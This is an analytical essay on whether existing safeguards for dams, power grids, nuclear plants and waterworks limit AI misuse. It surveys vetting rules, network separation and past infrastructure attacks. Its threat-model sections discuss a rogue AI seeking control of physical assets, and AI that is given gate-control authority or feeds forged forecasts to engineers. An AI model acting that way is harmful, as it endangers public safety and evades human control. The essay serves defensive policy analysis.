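# Whether existing access controls and safety systems for critical infrastructure already limit AI misuse

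## The argument that critical systems are already protected

A critical system is equipment or an organisation whose failure or misuse could kill many people or cut off an essential service. Examples include power grids, chemical plants, waterworks, large dams and nuclear weapons. For decades, their owners have guarded them against both accidents and attacks with licences, fences, separate computer networks, shutdown equipment and round-the-clock staff. A safeguard is any rule, device or person that prevents, stops or limits harm.

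People who study AI risk disagree about how well existing safeguards limit misuse. Some argue that AI can do only limited harm through critical systems because anyone using it must still get past those safeguards. Others reply that engineers and regulators designed them with human intruders and human mistakes in mind. The more effective the safeguards are against AI misuse, the weaker the case for restricting AI models themselves.

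### What it takes to open a dam gate

Wivenhoe Dam, on the Brisbane River upstream of Brisbane in Queensland, Australia, stores water and holds back floods. Together with the nearby Somerset Dam, it provides 70 per cent of the storage in the regional water grid. Suppose somebody wants its gates open during a flood. Seqwater, the state authority that owns both dams, has to follow the rules in its *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2024).

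The state's water minister approves the manual, and may do so only if satisfied that its procedures minimise risk to human life. A release plan sets how much water leaves the dam and when. Only the duty senior flood operations engineer, a role held by one person at a time, can approve that plan. The engineer must hold state registration, know the principles of dam design and have at least five years' suitable experience. The engineer does not operate the gates, but sends the direction to a supervisor at the dam, one of at least two operators who must be available there. Every operator must complete flood training each year before the wet season. An engineer who wants to depart from the written procedures needs authorisation from the head of the state water department. If the telephones, the radio network and email all fail, the supervisor takes charge of releases and follows a separate written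 procedure.

Someone who wanted to cause a flood by opening a dam's gates would have to get past many people. But most of these safeguards are rules, which only constrain people who accept them. A command that reached the gate machinery by another route would bypass the engineer, and only the equipment on that route could stop it.

Engineers call such equipment operational technology (OT). It consists of the computers and devices that monitor and run physical equipment, as distinct from the office computing (IT) that handles email and payroll. Controllers, often called PLCs, do much of the work. They are small industrial computers that read sensors and drive pumps, valves or switches. Two kinds of safeguard surround them. An access control decides who or what may enter a site, use a system or give it commands. Examples include fences, passwords and Seqwater's rule about who approves a release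 plan. A safety system is separate from the equipment that runs the process, and brings the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. At a chemical plant, it might cut off the feed when pressure climbs too high. The difference matters for AI because access control depends on telling authorised commands from unauthorised ones, whereas a safety system responds to physical conditions such as pressure, regardless of who gave the command.

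Many dams have fewer barriers to an attacker than Wivenhoe. The Bowman Dam in Rye, New York, is only about 20 feet tall and has a digitally controlled gate meant to limit flooding of nearby homes, according to PBS's *Banks, dam targeted by Iranian hackers, U.S. says; 7 charged* (2016). The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleged in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* (2016) that one of the accused repeatedly got into the dam's control systems over three weeks in 2013. That access would normally have let the intruder move the gate, but someone had manually disconnected the gate for maintenance.

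Hackers did succeed in releasing water from a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, in April 2025. They let out 500 litres a second for four hours before anyone detected and stopped the attack, according to the authorities cited in ArcticToday's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). Nobody was hurt, and an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek described no danger to the surrounding area. If the American allegations are right, access control did not keep the intruder out in either case. A maintenance job at Rye and the modest flow of water at Bremanger limited the harm.

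The deadliest of these incidents, at Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver, Canada, involved no intruder. On 1 October 2020 the dam's spillway gate lowered itself without warning, the flow just downstream rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second, and a father and son died. Metro Vancouver, the dam's owner, named human error in programming the gate's control system as the clearest contributing factor. The case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)* describes two earlier unexpected releases. After the gate dropped in 2001 and trapped four fishermen, the owner replaced the mechanical controls with an electronic automated system. After the second release, in 2002, it added redundant measuring systems, internal alarms and lockout procedures for workers, but decided against a public warning system because of technical problems. These measures did not protect the people in the river in 2020,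 when the control system itself gave the wrong instruction. Restricting who can operate a gate does little to prevent mistakes by a person or system authorised to operate it.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument that existing safeguards already limit AI misuse runs like this:

1. Safeguards restrict dangerous actions through critical systems. Nobody can open a floodgate or overheat a reactor just by wanting to.
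2. The restrictions apply whatever tool a person uses, AI included.
3. The restrictions hold against the skill, the speed and the number of attempts that AI adds.
4. So AI adds little danger through these systems.

The argument's conclusion is about the danger that AI adds. A poorly guarded dam is dangerous with or without AI, so a defender of the argument can concede everything about Bremanger and still hold that AI would not make such episodes much more frequent or much worse. For the same reason, the argument depends mostly on the claim that the restrictions hold. Restrictions can apply equally to every attacker and still fail against one whom AI has made more capable.

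### Keeping humans in charge of the physical world

Timothy B. Lee made an early, general version of the argument in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023). He was writing a week after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn that machines smarter than people might enslave or kill them. Lee calls that outlook "singularism", the view that a superintelligent AI could take over the world if it wanted to, so everything depends on giving it the right goals. He proposes "physicalism" instead, which holds that intelligence alone is not enough to control the world. That also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them, so Lee argues that the better plan is to keep humans firmly in control of physical assets.

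The supporting example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that such a weapon was possible, but building it took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and the decision to use it was President Truman's. An AI with a brilliant plan would be in Szilard's position, or a worse one, since it would also need people alive to mend power lines and replace failing servers.

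Lee relies on a cybersecurity expert's short list of the most significant attacks on infrastructure in the previous 15 years. A computer worm slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. Hackers cut power to about 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. A ransomware attack on billing systems shut down an American fuel pipeline for a few days in 2021. Lee finds the list reassuring and judges that even a very large increase in such attacks would be a nuisance rather than an existential threat.

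The list is decent evidence that human attackers found critical systems hard to wreck, or did not try very hard. It is weaker evidence about attackers with AI, because all three episodes predate AI systems that could do much of an attacker's work. The Ukrainian case also depended on workers who knew how to run the grid by hand, a capability that an owner can give up. Lee's subject was human extinction, and "nuisance" is relative to that. A contaminated water supply or a long winter blackout could kill many people and still fall well short of extinction.

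Lee's essay argues for securing the physical world and does not claim that it is already secure. Lee wants owners to harden power plants and factories against hacking, to put safety-critical systems on physically separate networks controlled by workers on site, and to be cautious with self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones. Lee's claim that a hostile AI will struggle to do great damage depends on humans keeping control of physical assets.

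### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect this safeguard to remain brittle even with better training, because whether a capability does harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user means it for a marketing campaign or for stealing an employee's password. Nothing in the email itself is malicious, because the harm comes from how the attacker combines it with other steps.

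Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences have to sit "downstream" of the model, where an attacker tries to use its output. Mail filters, browser protections, operating-system security and staff training defend against fraudulent emails, and checks on the purchase of materials defend against biological weapons. They expect such defences to resemble existing defences against attackers without AI, "adapted and strengthened" for attackers who have it.

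They also observe that most high-risk sectors are heavily regulated by rules that apply whether or not AI is involved. This is the closest published claim to the premise that restrictions apply whatever the tool, but it comes from a discussion of accidents and competition between countries that expressly sets misuse aside. The observation applies to a power company, which has a regulator and could lose its licence. Intruders have no regulator or licence, so in their case the premise depends on devices and vigilant staff.

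Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic that the restrictions will hold mainly because AI helps defenders too. Software developers can use it to find and repair flaws in their own programs before attackers find them. That works for organisations with the staff to do it. During the 2026 dispute over restricting powerful models, a former official of the US cybersecurity agency CISA pointed out in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that some operators of pumps, valves, turbines and treatment processes have no dedicated security team able to run advanced AI tools. Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrote the same year that society had connected its critical systems for efficiency and put off the security trade-offs. If that is right, some of the restrictions in the opening premise are weaker than the argument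 assumes.

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, agrees that separated networks, access controls and fail-safe equipment explain why attackers do not bring down infrastructure every day. But it gives equal weight to the difficulty of such attacks, which have taken even well-funded states months or years to prepare, and argues that AI reduces both the expertise and the time required. Its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor seems to be about where the protection comes from. If it comes from the safeguards themselves, AI changes little, but if much of it has come from the scarcity of people able to defeat them, AI could weaken it even with the safeguards still in place.

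Narayanan and Kapoor also treat present protection as insufficient. They call for hardening critical infrastructure and, more broadly, for building resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm, through early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and help for defenders in adopting AI. They exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their analysis does not support extending the argument to nuclear weapons.

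### Three routes to a critical system

AI might affect a dam by three routes. On the outside route, AI helps someone without authority break in. On the delegated route, the operator connects AI to the critical system and gives it access or authority. On the human route, false or persuasive material from an AI leads people with legitimate authority to misuse that authority, perhaps unknowingly. An action *inherits* a safeguard if the safeguard still constrains it when AI takes or shapes the action. Otherwise, the action *bypasses* the safeguard.

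At Wivenhoe, an intruder's command would bypass the minister, the department and the engineer. It would face only whatever passwords, network barriers and mechanical limits lay between the intruder and the gate.

Delegation to an AI system could keep more of the chain or much less, depending on the task. Seqwater's engineers already use software, the Gate Operations Model, to work out a release plan. If the authority replaced that software with an AI system, a registered engineer would still have to approve the plan, and the safeguard would depend on the engineer's ability to spot a bad one. If it let the AI direct the gates, the access controls would allow the commands, since the AI would be an authorised user. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations would do this carelessly, because they expect that an AI system would first have to prove reliable in less critical work. However, they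 would not rely on a human to approve every step, because they expect that either the human would start approving steps without scrutiny or competitors with fewer checks would win out. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and the narrowest permissions that the job allows.

An engineer who acted on a forged forecast would satisfy the rules on registration, experience and authority and still release the wrong amount of water. The useful safeguard is a habit of checking, and Seqwater lists "independently corroborated information" among the things an engineer may weigh. Both essays offer some reassurance about persuasion, but it doesn't cover this case, because the engineer would open the gates in the sincere belief that the dam was in danger. Lee finds it hard to imagine an AI inspiring the loyalty it would need from co-conspirators over months or years, and Narayanan and Kapoor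 predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The deceived engineer would be neither conspiring nor acting against self-interest.

Each premise therefore has to be tested against all three routes, because a safeguard that works against one may be irrelevant to another. For example, isolating a control network from outside connections could stop every remote intruder but would not help an engineer relying on a wrong forecast.

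## Vetting and licensing of the people who run critical systems

The duty engineer at Wivenhoe Dam can order a gate open because other people decided in advance to trust that engineer. Power companies and nuclear plants make the same decision about large numbers of employees and contractors. A newcomer usually starts with a background check, which confirms identity and looks for a criminal record. Next comes training and, for some jobs, an examination for a licence. The employer then opens a computer account with only the permissions the job needs, which engineers call role-based access. A maintenance planner, for example, can read a pump's pressure but cannot start the pump. Anyone who has not finished the process may enter only with an escort who has. When people leave, the employer takes back their badges and closes their accounts.

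Background checks are meant to catch bad intentions, examinations are meant to catch incompetence, and account limits reduce the damage if either goes undetected. How much of this the law requires depends heavily on what the person will run.

### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its personnel standard is *CIP-004-7*. Owners first sort their control systems into high, medium and low impact, according to how much their misuse could harm the grid. The vetting rules cover high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems that can be reached over a network from outside their protected zone.

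For those systems, the owner must confirm each person's identity and search seven years of criminal records before giving access, and must repeat the assessment at least every seven years. Contractors and vendors' staff need the same checks. Everyone must complete cybersecurity training before getting access and again every 15 months, though an owner may waive the initial training in a declared emergency. Once a quarter, the owner compares the list of people who have access with the list of those it has authorised. Every 15 months, it also checks that each account has only the permissions it should. When an employee is dismissed or resigns, the owner must remove their unescorted entry and remote access within 24 hours. At high-impact sites, it then has 30 days to change any shared passwords the person knew.

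The standard leaves owners a lot of discretion. It requires them to have criteria for judging a criminal record but lists no disqualifying offence, so two neighbouring utilities could reach opposite decisions about the same applicant. If an owner can't complete the full seven-year search, it searches as much of that period as it can and records why the search was incomplete. A separate NERC standard requires control-room operators who balance and switch the grid to pass a certification examination.

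Owners that have only low-impact systems are exempt from CIP-004. Each of these systems matters little by itself, but an attacker might take over many at once. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose approval makes NERC's standards binding in the United States, cited that danger in March 2026 when it approved a different standard for low-impact systems. FERC (2026) said the standard's new controls include authentication of remote users. Authentication confirms that a login is genuine but does not check the background of the person using it.

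On the same day, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the commission approved revisions to eleven standards to accommodate virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that share hardware. The law firm Morgan Lewis lists CIP-004 among them in *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026). The revisions take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

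### Nuclear power plants

US nuclear plants have to find out far more about a person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its controls on who may enter after the attacks of September 2001, according to NRC's *Access Authorization*. The current rule, eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, requires "high assurance" that people with access are trustworthy and reliable. It applies to anyone who will go unescorted into a plant's protected area or the vital areas inside it. It also covers people who never enter those areas but whose duties let them affect safety "by electronic means, either on site or remotely".

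The plant questions former employers and people who know the applicant but are not close family. It reviews the applicant's credit history and entire criminal record. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist assesses every applicant with a standard test and interviews those whose results raise concern or whose jobs are critical. A reviewing official at the plant may grant access only after these checks. Applicants whom another plant has turned away cannot enter, even with an escort, until they have gone through the full process again.

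Vetting continues after hiring. Workers must pass an examination on recognising worrying behaviour in colleagues, take a refresher every year and report what they see. They must also report their own arrests. If a periodic re-check is overdue, the plant must withdraw access until the check is complete. Reactor operators also need a personal licence from the NRC, which requires passing a written examination and an operating test. The licence lasts six years, and operators must requalify regularly during that time.

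| | Grid, high-impact and some medium-impact systems | Nuclear power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Past seven years; repeated every seven years | Entire record; updated every five years, or three for critical jobs |
| Credit history | Not required | Before access; re-checked on the same schedule |
| Psychological assessment | Not required | Before access; repeated every five years for critical jobs |
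| Training tied to access | Cybersecurity, every 15 months | Behavioural observation, about every 12 months |
| Review of who has access | Every quarter | Every 31 days for vital areas |

The "critical jobs" include reactor operators, armed guards and the administrators of plant computer networks. The NRC evidently regards network administrators as comparable to reactor operators.

Some of these requirements may soon be loosened. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June under a presidential order to cut regulatory burdens, would drop the repeat credit checks, which the commission argues add little to criminal-history updates and colleagues' observations. A supervisor who sees a worker often enough to judge their reliability would no longer have to write an annual review. Plants would audit their access programmes every 36 months instead of 24, and those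 that joined an FBI service that automatically reports new arrests could run fewer repeat criminal checks. Some plants could also skip psychological assessments if they showed that no attack could achieve sabotage, even if nobody intervened. eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* already provides a separate programme for certain new reactors.

NRC chairman Ho K. Nieh said in the agency's announcement that the changes would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), replied that the aim was simply to save reactor owners money and that the plan would leave plants more open to attack. It was criticising the whole package, which also changes the rules on armed guards and exercises. The case on personnel alone is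 more mixed. An automatic notice of an arrest is probably better than a search every five years, but debt can make an employee easier to recruit, and a criminal record will not reveal it. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order.

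### Drinking water

No comparable federal regime exists for the people who run American waterworks. States already audit public water systems through sanitary surveys, which take place every three years according to NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to establish at least minimal cybersecurity oversight by issuing a memorandum stating that existing regulations required these surveys to cover the cybersecurity of operational technology.

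Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court that April. According to a summary on JD Supra, they argued that it was really a new rule, which the EPA had made without the public notice the law requires. Two associations of water utilities joined the litigation. One, the American Water Works Association, supported stronger cybersecurity but maintained that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job" (AWWA, 2023). The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July. The EPA withdrew the memorandum in October, and Fox (2023) cited the litigation as the reason in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*. EPA's *Cybersecurity in Sanitary Surveys* still records the withdrawal and says the agency will work with states and utilities using the tools that remain.

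The main remaining federal duty comes from America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. Community water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their electronic systems, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to the EPA every five years that they have reviewed both. The act doesn't set a security standard they have to meet. Most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are below the threshold, although together they serve a small share of the population. States certify water operators, but mainly for competence in treating and distributing water. Some states go further, such as New Jersey, which has required many of its water suppliers to run cybersecurity programmes since 2017.

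A network administrator at a nuclear plant must undergo a psychological assessment and a credit check, but federal law doesn't require even a criminal record search for someone with the same control over a city's chlorine dosing. This seriously weakens the claim that critical systems are already protected, because the claim treats them as one group.

Australia's 2023 rules on critical infrastructure require owners to assess the suitability of workers in critical positions, but they cover a water or sewerage utility only if it serves at least 100,000 connections. A 2022 European Union directive requires governments to set the conditions under which critical operators may request background checks on staff, but it does not require operators to request them.

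### Insiders and inattentive guards

Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed radio-controlled equipment at sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Queensland. He resigned in December 1999 and then applied for a job with the local council, which turned him down. Between February and April 2000 he sent unauthorised commands to the stations on at least 46 occasions. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. Staff at first blamed the trouble on faults in the new installation. Police eventually stopped Boden's car and found a computer and radio equipment in it, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

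Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss, who reconstructed the case in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (2008), stressed that Boden was an insider who had never worked for the organisation he attacked. NERC's present rules would cover a contractor like him and require the owner to end remote access within a day. They would have helped only partly, because Boden had kept the knowledge and the means to send commands, which closing an account doesn't take away.

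Vetted guards failed to act during a break-in at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States stores weapons-grade uranium. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences, reached the wall of the main uranium storehouse, painted slogans on it and hammered at it. The Energy Department's Inspector General reported the next month that guards inside had heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months, and staff had grown used to frequent false alarms. The guards held security clearances and had trained for much more serious attacks. A few weeks later, a federal inspector found a copy of the guards' security knowledge test, with answers, in one of their patrol vehicles.

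Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security at Harvard and Stanford, collected such episodes in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They found the same errors in organisations as different as banks, armies and nuclear laboratories. Managers assume that traitors work somewhere else. They rely on background checks, then explain away warning signs in people who have passed them. They also assume that staff follow security rules, though staff under pressure to get work done often don't. In the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast, one of the book's cases, two managers were needed to open the vault, so the robbers held both men's families hostage. Both managers were still trustworthy, and background checks could not have predicted what they would do under that threat.

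Bunn and Sagan also report that in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, the thieves were insiders or had an insider's help. This may partly reflect how well fences and guards stop outsiders, and not only weak vetting.

Maroochy and Y-12 prove that vetting can fail and suggest how, but none of these cases can show how often it fails. Bunn and Sagan chose failures to learn how organisations go wrong. Someone who considered sabotage but gave up after learning about the checks leaves no record, and neither does someone who never applied. An employer may also never discover a successful insider, or may prefer not to publicise one.

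The nearest thing to a count of the workers that vetting catches comes from drug and alcohol testing. In 2025, 1,174 workers at US nuclear plants failed those tests, the highest total in five years, according to an NRC presentation cited in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026). But a worker who fails a drug test is rarely a saboteur, and a rising total could mean more drug use or better detection.

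### Rules about persons, organisations and acts

Whether a rule constrains AI depends on whether it applies to a person, an organisation or an act. Many of the strictest rules apply to a person. References, credit history, psychological tests and licences are all designed for people with a past to investigate and a career or liberty to lose. Other rules apply to an organisation, which must keep lists, carry out audits, write emergency plans and answer to a regulator. A third group applies to an act, whoever attempts it. This group includes role-based limits on accounts and the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which no one may act alone.

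An intruder who steals an operator's login bypasses every rule about the person who holds it, because the control system checks only the account. The organisation's duties may eventually expose the intruder, but a quarterly comparison of lists is slow and would not flag an account that belongs to a real, authorised employee. The limits on what that account can do still apply, whether the intruder is a person or a program.

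The existing rules are harder to apply to software that the operator itself installs. CIP-004's background checks and the nuclear rule both apply to "individuals". A plant would have to vet the administrator who connected an AI system to its network, but the rule has no procedure for vetting the AI. Even an operator that treated AI as an insider would have to invent an equivalent of the reference check. CIP-004's quarterly review also checks whether individuals have authorisation, but its 15-month review covers "all user accounts" and their privileges. Read literally, the 15-month review would cover an account used by an AI system, and the owner would have to justify what that account can do.

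Account limits may also fail to stop a deceived employee, such as the engineer with the forged forecast, because the account can permit the action. Requiring a second person to confirm the action can still help, provided that person doesn't rely on the same false information.

Rules about acts therefore have the widest reach, but many of them, like most of the safeguards at Wivenhoe, exist only as written procedures, which an intruder can ignore. Software that the operator installs will wait for a second approval only if its designers built in that requirement and it works as intended. These rules are dependable only when the equipment enforces them.

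## Keeping control networks separate from the outside

The simplest technical way to enforce a rule about who may give commands is to block everyone else's path to the controllers. At a waterworks, the office network needs email and web access but the network that runs the pumps does not, so engineers keep the two separate and allow as few connections between them as they can.

### The Purdue model

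Most owners plan this separation with the Purdue model, which a laboratory at Purdue University in Indiana developed around 1990. The model sorts a company's computers into levels according to how close they are to the physical process. Garton (2019), in *Purdue Model Framework for Industrial Control Systems & Cybersecurity Segmentation*, describes the original levels and a buffer that engineers added later. At a waterworks they would look roughly like this:

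| Level | Function | At a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Outside connections | Suppliers' support services, cloud software |
| 4 | Business systems | Email, billing, payroll |
| 3.5 | Buffer zone | Gateway for remote access, copies of plant data |
| 3 | Site operations | Production schedules, maintenance records, stored readings |
| 2 | Supervision | Control-room screens |
| 1 | Controllers | The device that starts and stops a pump |
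| 0 | Physical process | Pumps, valves, water-level sensors |

The model's creators did not intend it for security, according to SANS's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*. It became popular in security because it shows where to put defences. The basic rule is that firewalls, which filter network traffic, should let only neighbouring levels communicate, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. An office computer at level 4 then cannot communicate directly with a controller at level 1.

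Suppose an engineer at head office needs to change the speed of a pump at an unstaffed station. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners in six other countries, describes the checks that such a command should pass. The engineer first connects to a gateway in the buffer zone. The gateway confirms the engineer's identity with a password and a second proof, such as a security key, and checks that access is open for this job. It then relays the session to a computer at level 3. The firewall between them accepts the connection only if it comes from the gateway and goes to a machine on the firewall's list.

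At level 2, the control-room software checks whether the engineer's account may adjust that pump. A more advanced filter between that software and the controller can distinguish a request to read a value from a request to change one, and can reject a speed outside the expected range. The controller then drives the motor.

Data travels the other way, out of the control network. A sensor measures the water in a tank, the controller passes the figure to the control room, and a level 3 database called a historian stores it. The historian sends a copy to a second historian in the buffer zone, across a boundary that only lets data out. Managers who want the figure log in and query the copy, so their requests never reach the original historian.

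Many plants lack some of these checks, and NCSC presents them as goals rather than minimum requirements. The controllers themselves often have few defences, so they depend on the boundaries above them. Those boundaries mostly check who sent a message, where it came from and whether it has the right form. They can't check whether running a pump faster is appropriate at the time, so commands sent with a stolen login get through here too.

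### Air gaps, one-way links and remote access

The strictest form of separation is an air gap, meaning no network connection. Older control systems were commonly air-gapped because nobody had a reason to connect them. But people still carry laptops and storage devices in and out of air-gapped sites. The worm that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment reached machines with no internet connection.

A less drastic option is a one-way link, or data diode, which is hardware that can physically carry data in only one direction. If it points outwards, the plant can publish its readings but nobody can send a command back through it. Most access controls depend on the defender's skill relative to the attacker's, but extra skill doesn't help an attacker send data back through this link, because it has no return path. An AI service on the outer side could predict that a pump was about to fail, but could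 not use the link to stop the pump.

The guarantee covers only the direction of data on that link. A diode that brings files into a plant does not make the files safe. Some owners install two diodes, one in each direction, to restore two-way communication, which NCSC advises against.

Owners who need to send commands from outside have to settle for monitored remote access. NCSC recommends a single gateway for all suppliers, connections that open only when needed, and a record of every session. It also recommends that owners rehearse disconnecting the plant from outside networks. A well-designed network could let an owner disconnect one compromised supplier and leave the others working, but an owner whose network has no internal divisions may have to disconnect everything.

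There is usually a sensible reason for each new connection. NIST attributes the growing integration of plant and business networks to cost reduction and the need for "business agility". Managers want live production figures, and manufacturers want to spot worn parts before they break. A technician who can adjust a remote pump from a desk saves hours of driving. The harm a connection can do is harder to see, because it comes mainly from an attack, which is unlikely, and may fall on a different department. NCSC recommends a written business case for every connection, with a named senior person who accepts the risk. That works only for connections the owner knows about, and CISA warned in July 2026 that suppliers and contractors had installed mobile modems that might not appear in any record.

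### Counting exposed devices

Some owners have no effective separation, so anyone on the internet can reach their devices. The best recent count comes from Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet. It found an average of about 134,000 machines running industrial control services in early 2026, roughly 4 per cent more than in 2024 (Censys, 2026). North America had about 38 per cent of them. Europe's share fell from 36.5 to 32 per cent over the same period, while Asia's rose.

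*All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) uses Censys's raw data to count industrial machines that can be reached from the internet. Earlier surveys often counted any machine that seemed to be listening for industrial traffic. The newer method sends a message in an industrial protocol, a language that controllers use, and counts the machine only if it replies correctly. Using 17 protocols, the researchers found around 150,000 addresses in 175 countries.

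Many of those addresses belonged to honeypots, decoys that imitate industrial controllers so that security researchers can study attackers. Mladenov and colleagues estimated that honeypots made up about 15 per cent of the total in April 2024 and 25 per cent in January 2025. For some protocols the share was as high as 92 per cent. In its own August 2026 figures, Censys left out machines it judged unlikely to be real, but nobody has a definitive test for honeypots.

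*2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), from a second company, Bitsight, reports a higher figure of around 180,000 addresses a month across 15 protocols in 2025. Exposure had been rising in 2024. On the 13 protocols that Bitsight had tracked throughout, it peaked in January 2025 and then stayed near 170,000. Bitsight counts by month rather than by year because many devices change address often, which can make one device look like several. Together, the two companies' figures suggest that exposure is roughly flat, since Censys's 4 per cent rise is small compared with the uncertainty about decoys.

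A device that can be reached from the internet may not control anything dangerous. *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)*, Censys research published by the Cloud Security Alliance, found more than 40,000 exposed devices in the United States. Over half used protocols for building automation, which runs systems such as heating and lifts, and only about 18,000 were more likely to control industrial systems. A scan usually can't show whether a device runs a city's main pumping station or a car wash.

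It is often hard to tell who owns an exposed device. About 70 per cent of exposed machines are on consumer and mobile networks, according to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), so the public registration names the telecoms company rather than the owner. A researcher who finds an exposed controller in a pump house may not know whom to warn.

### Four attacks

In late 2023 an Iranian group calling itself CyberAv3ngers attacked water controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. Hackread's *US and Europe Account for 73% of Global Exposed ICS Systems* reports that the group took over equipment at a water facility in Pennsylvania and displayed an anti-Israel message. The controller regulated pressure at one booster station serving two townships near Aliquippa. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices,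 at least 34 of them in the United States. The clearest physical effect was in Ireland, where about 180 households in County Mayo lost water for two days.

The control networks in these cases were hardly separated from the outside, so separation could not protect them. The harm stayed small because the sites were small and staff could take over by hand. Many owners evidently did not act on the warning. In July 2026 the FBI and the EPA reported attacks on exposed controllers at water systems in at least seven states, and Censys notes that the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

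The three Ukrainian regional electricity companies that lost control of their substations on 23 December 2015 were better protected, with firewalls between their office and control networks. The intruders spent months inside the companies' networks before cutting power to about 225,000 customers, by the US government's count. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored supply within about six hours. The control centres were still not fully working two months later.

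Keeping control networks separate from the outside probably gave the Ukrainian companies months to find the intruders, but nobody did. The crews, a different safeguard, kept the blackout short.

Colonial Pipeline had almost the opposite experience. On 7 May 2021 the company found ransomware, software that locks up files until the victim pays, in its business systems. It shut down the pipeline to keep the ransomware from spreading to the control systems. Investigators found no evidence that the intruders had reached them. The pipeline carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company restarted it on 12 May. Filling stations across the south-east ran out of petrol, partly because of panic buying.

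The boundary between Colonial's office and control networks may have held, but the company had to decide within hours whether to keep pumping, and apparently did not trust the boundary enough to do so. A pipeline can also depend on office computers for orders and billing, even when no intruder can cross from one network to the other. NCSC now advises owners to consider whether the failure of a business system could stop a physical process. Shutting down the pipeline may have been the right decision, but as a result an attack on office computers interrupted the fuel supply for five days.

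The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 tested the separation of control networks at several kinds of site. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms. The farms lost contact with local grid operators but kept generating electricity. The intruders' access also put generation at risk. CERT Polska says the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

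On the same day, the intruders tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software on the plant's computers detected the damage as it began and stopped it on more than 100 machines. Suspicious activity there went back to March. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's analysis suggests that the national grid was unlikely to collapse. The loss of heating during a cold snap was probably the more serious danger.

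The intruders got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that they shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use. They were active in the control network from about 5:30 to 10:10 that morning. Staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The plant first blamed a contractor's engineer, because contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and it reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks.

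Investigators ruled out direct exposure to the internet, so an internet scan would have missed this plant's failed separation. The plant used a private communications network that the grid company managed, and much of the industry regarded such networks as safe. CERT Polska now advises owners to treat any network they do not control as no more trustworthy than the internet. The counts of exposed devices therefore leave out plants that their owners wrongly believe are isolated.

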